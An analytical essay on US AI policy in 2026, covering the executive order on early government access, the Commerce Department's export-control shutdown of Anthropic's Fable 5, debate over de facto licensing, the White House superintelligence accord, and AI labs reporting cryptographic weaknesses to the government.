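On June 2 Trump signed the order that set up voluntary early access to powerful models. Under the text published in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release a model to other "trusted partners". That limited release may itself come well before the public one. Before the signing, some in the industry had pushed for a 14-day limit, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

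The director of the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's codebreaking agency, decides which models the order covers after consulting other officials, based on a classified test of what a model can do in cyberattacks. The order has no equivalent test for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Trump strengthened the security channel for hacking and left the work on those weapons to CAISI and NNSA, under whatever terms they already had.

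Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, a disclaimer whose limits became important ten days later.

### Nineteen days without Fable

In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its more restricted Mythos 5, to the public. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that someone could jailbreak both models, Axios reported. The following night the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using either model. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every user, and it took both models offline.

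Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic had known about the danger and had failed to "honor" the June order, but Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A source close to Anthropic also denied that the company had refused to fix the problem. Officials had threatened export controls about two weeks earlier, after learning that Mythos had reached a foreign entity that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The source said the entity was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without needing a threat.

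Both accounts cast doubt on the claim that the system was voluntary. Saying that a company failed to honor the arrangement implies that the company had an obligation. And if officials had approved Fable, they were clearing releases in practice, even though Trump's order disclaimed any power to require clearance.

The legal basis was also shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company needs a license for a particular kind of export. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreigners everywhere. Under the export rules, a company that gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can be treated as exporting it, but only if the company "releases" the technology. A Fable user sees the model's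 answers, never its weights or code, and Commerce had said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

Commerce could reply that foreign developers copy a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own system on the answers, a practice Anthropic has often warned about. But the same rules exempt the finished form of ordinary software, which a determined rival can also reverse-engineer. The essay concludes that the legal backing "appears novel and uncertain". At least one outside company sued on June 23.

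Anthropic restored access to Fable on July 1, nineteen days after the order, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the shutdown made anyone safer. The journalist Amrith Ramkumar said in an interview with Sy and Hudgins (*Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*) that many security experts who had seen Amazon's report thought other models could do the same things. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed a letter complaining that the government had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems.

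The warning came in a phone call from another company's chief executive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the decision because it wasn't based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. CAISI's agreements would have let it check Amazon's claim about the model, but no public account describes CAISI taking part in the decision. That is a poor result for anyone who hoped the 2025 partnerships would provide the evidence for such decisions.

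The bureau that sent the letter had also sent the Biden administration's mandatory survey in January 2024, which only requested information. Trump revoked the order that led to the survey, and his officials then used the bureau's export powers to take two models off the market overnight.

### GPT-5.6 and the question of licensing

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26, two weeks after the Commerce letter. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but instead gave access to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI added that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump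 Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Adam Conner, who wrote that article for the left-leaning think tank, argued that the steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step created one. He used the same description that October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare. A writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached a similar conclusion on the day of OpenAI's launch. His *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto and involuntary preapproval regime.

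The June order's disclaimer does not clearly contradict them, because it limits only what officials can do under one section of the order. Another section leaves officials' powers under other laws untouched. The disclaimer also creates no right that a developer could enforce in court. Commerce could therefore impose a license requirement under export law without breaking the order. Just Security, another legal publication, argued that courts would quickly frustrate any permit system without plausible statutory backing. Commerce did cite a statute, and Fable was back eight days after the June 23 lawsuit, so a judge had little time to test the theory.

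A better way to judge Conner's description is to compare the order and that summer's events with a typical licensing system.

| Feature of a licensing system | In the June order | In June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before release | Disclaimed | OpenAI waited for a green light; Anthropic says it had approval for Fable |
| Known criteria | A classified test of hacking ability | None that the public could see |
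| Power to withdraw a product | None | Commerce used export controls |
| Reasons and a right of appeal | None | A confidential letter that did not fully explain itself |

Conner is right about the effect. For several weeks, two of the leading developers could not count on selling a new model without the administration's consent. OpenAI had no legal duty to limit GPT-5.6, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best product. The companies' position was in one respect worse than under licensing, because a licensed company usually knows what it has to prove and can appeal if it fails.

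There is less evidence that this became a standing system. The administration has kept the framework secret, so the public cannot tell whether later releases needed the same clearance. Officials pressed Meta to accept federal reviews that June but announced no penalty for refusing. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies, which fits the known cases better than a general rule does.

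These events most weakened the argument for cooperation in place of law. Supporters had promised that voluntary testing would avoid the delays of licensing, but in 2026 companies faced delays without the procedural protections a statute could provide. Conner thought the controls on Anthropic might have been legitimate, and he accepted that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. He wanted Congress to make any such power subject to disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. He also warned that an administration with a record of punishing its critics could use control over releases to demand changes to a model's output. People who want officials to be able to block models must take that danger seriously too, because a statute would give the same officials firmer authority.

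### The September accord

The administration's next step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on September 29, four days after Anthropic lost in the appeals court, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, is not among the six.

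The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed on several with a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31 each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. It should also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

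*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reduces the terms to three instructions, the last of which is "police yourselves". Each company will choose and presumably pay its own auditor, so the arrangement adds a second opinion without much independence. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the existing deadlines do not require a company to show an auditor's findings to CAISI, Congress or the public.

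Even so, the accord could fill part of a gap in the 2025 arrangement. An auditor who monitors model safety in general might look at misalignment, which no federal body is explicitly assigned to test. The accord also brought Meta, which had held out against federal reviews that June, into a public commitment. The value of that commitment will be clearer once the auditors either have access to the companies' internal models or complain that they lack it. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, which would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into binding rules.

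### Flaws in the internet's encryption

By the end of 2026, Anthropic had many reasons to tell the government as little as possible, but it still reported one of the most sensitive findings any AI company is known to have made. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

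The public first heard about the discoveries on December 2, when the NSA and two other federal cyber offices announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting some cryptography now in use. The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The newer methods are meant to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics, so the weaknesses do not affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

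This is strong evidence that serious findings still reach the government through the security channel, and supporters of cooperation have no better example from either year. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk and defended that label in court. Anthropic's warning still reached the NSA, which acted on it. No statute required Anthropic or OpenAI to report what they had found, and the 2023 reporting duty that might have covered it no longer existed.

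It is a favorable case for them, though. Security researchers commonly report a flaw privately so that others can fix it before criminals learn of it. The two companies also depend on the same encryption as everyone else, and neither had to give up a product to report the problem. A finding that a new model could help a novice make a pathogen would be a harder test of goodwill, because the obvious response might be to cancel the launch. The June events also make it hard to say how far goodwill was the motive. A company that had seen Commerce withdraw Fable would have had good reason to fear the consequences of keeping such a discovery to itself.

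Outsiders also cannot check how quickly the companies acted, because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries along with their methods. Withholding the methods is sensible, but without the dates, "promptly" could mean a day or two months. A law with a reporting deadline would at least let an inspector find out how long they took.

The government communicated the news badly. On November 30 Anthropic described a theoretical attack on some of the newer encryption, though independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Two days later came official warnings about older encryption, one urgent and the other reassuring. Even specialists struggled to work out how bad the problem was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), and Bitcoin's price plunged. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings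 spark confusion*, Geller (2026) found experts who saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption but still wanted businesses to upgrade quickly. The coordinated statements of December 5 were partly meant to repair the damage.

In his own statement that day, Clayton said it was "critical" that the companies act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". The accord's published deadlines cover teams, auditors, controls and boards, but not reporting discoveries to the government. Officials and companies had worked out such reporting case by case, much as they did in 2025, but this time the events of June encouraged them.
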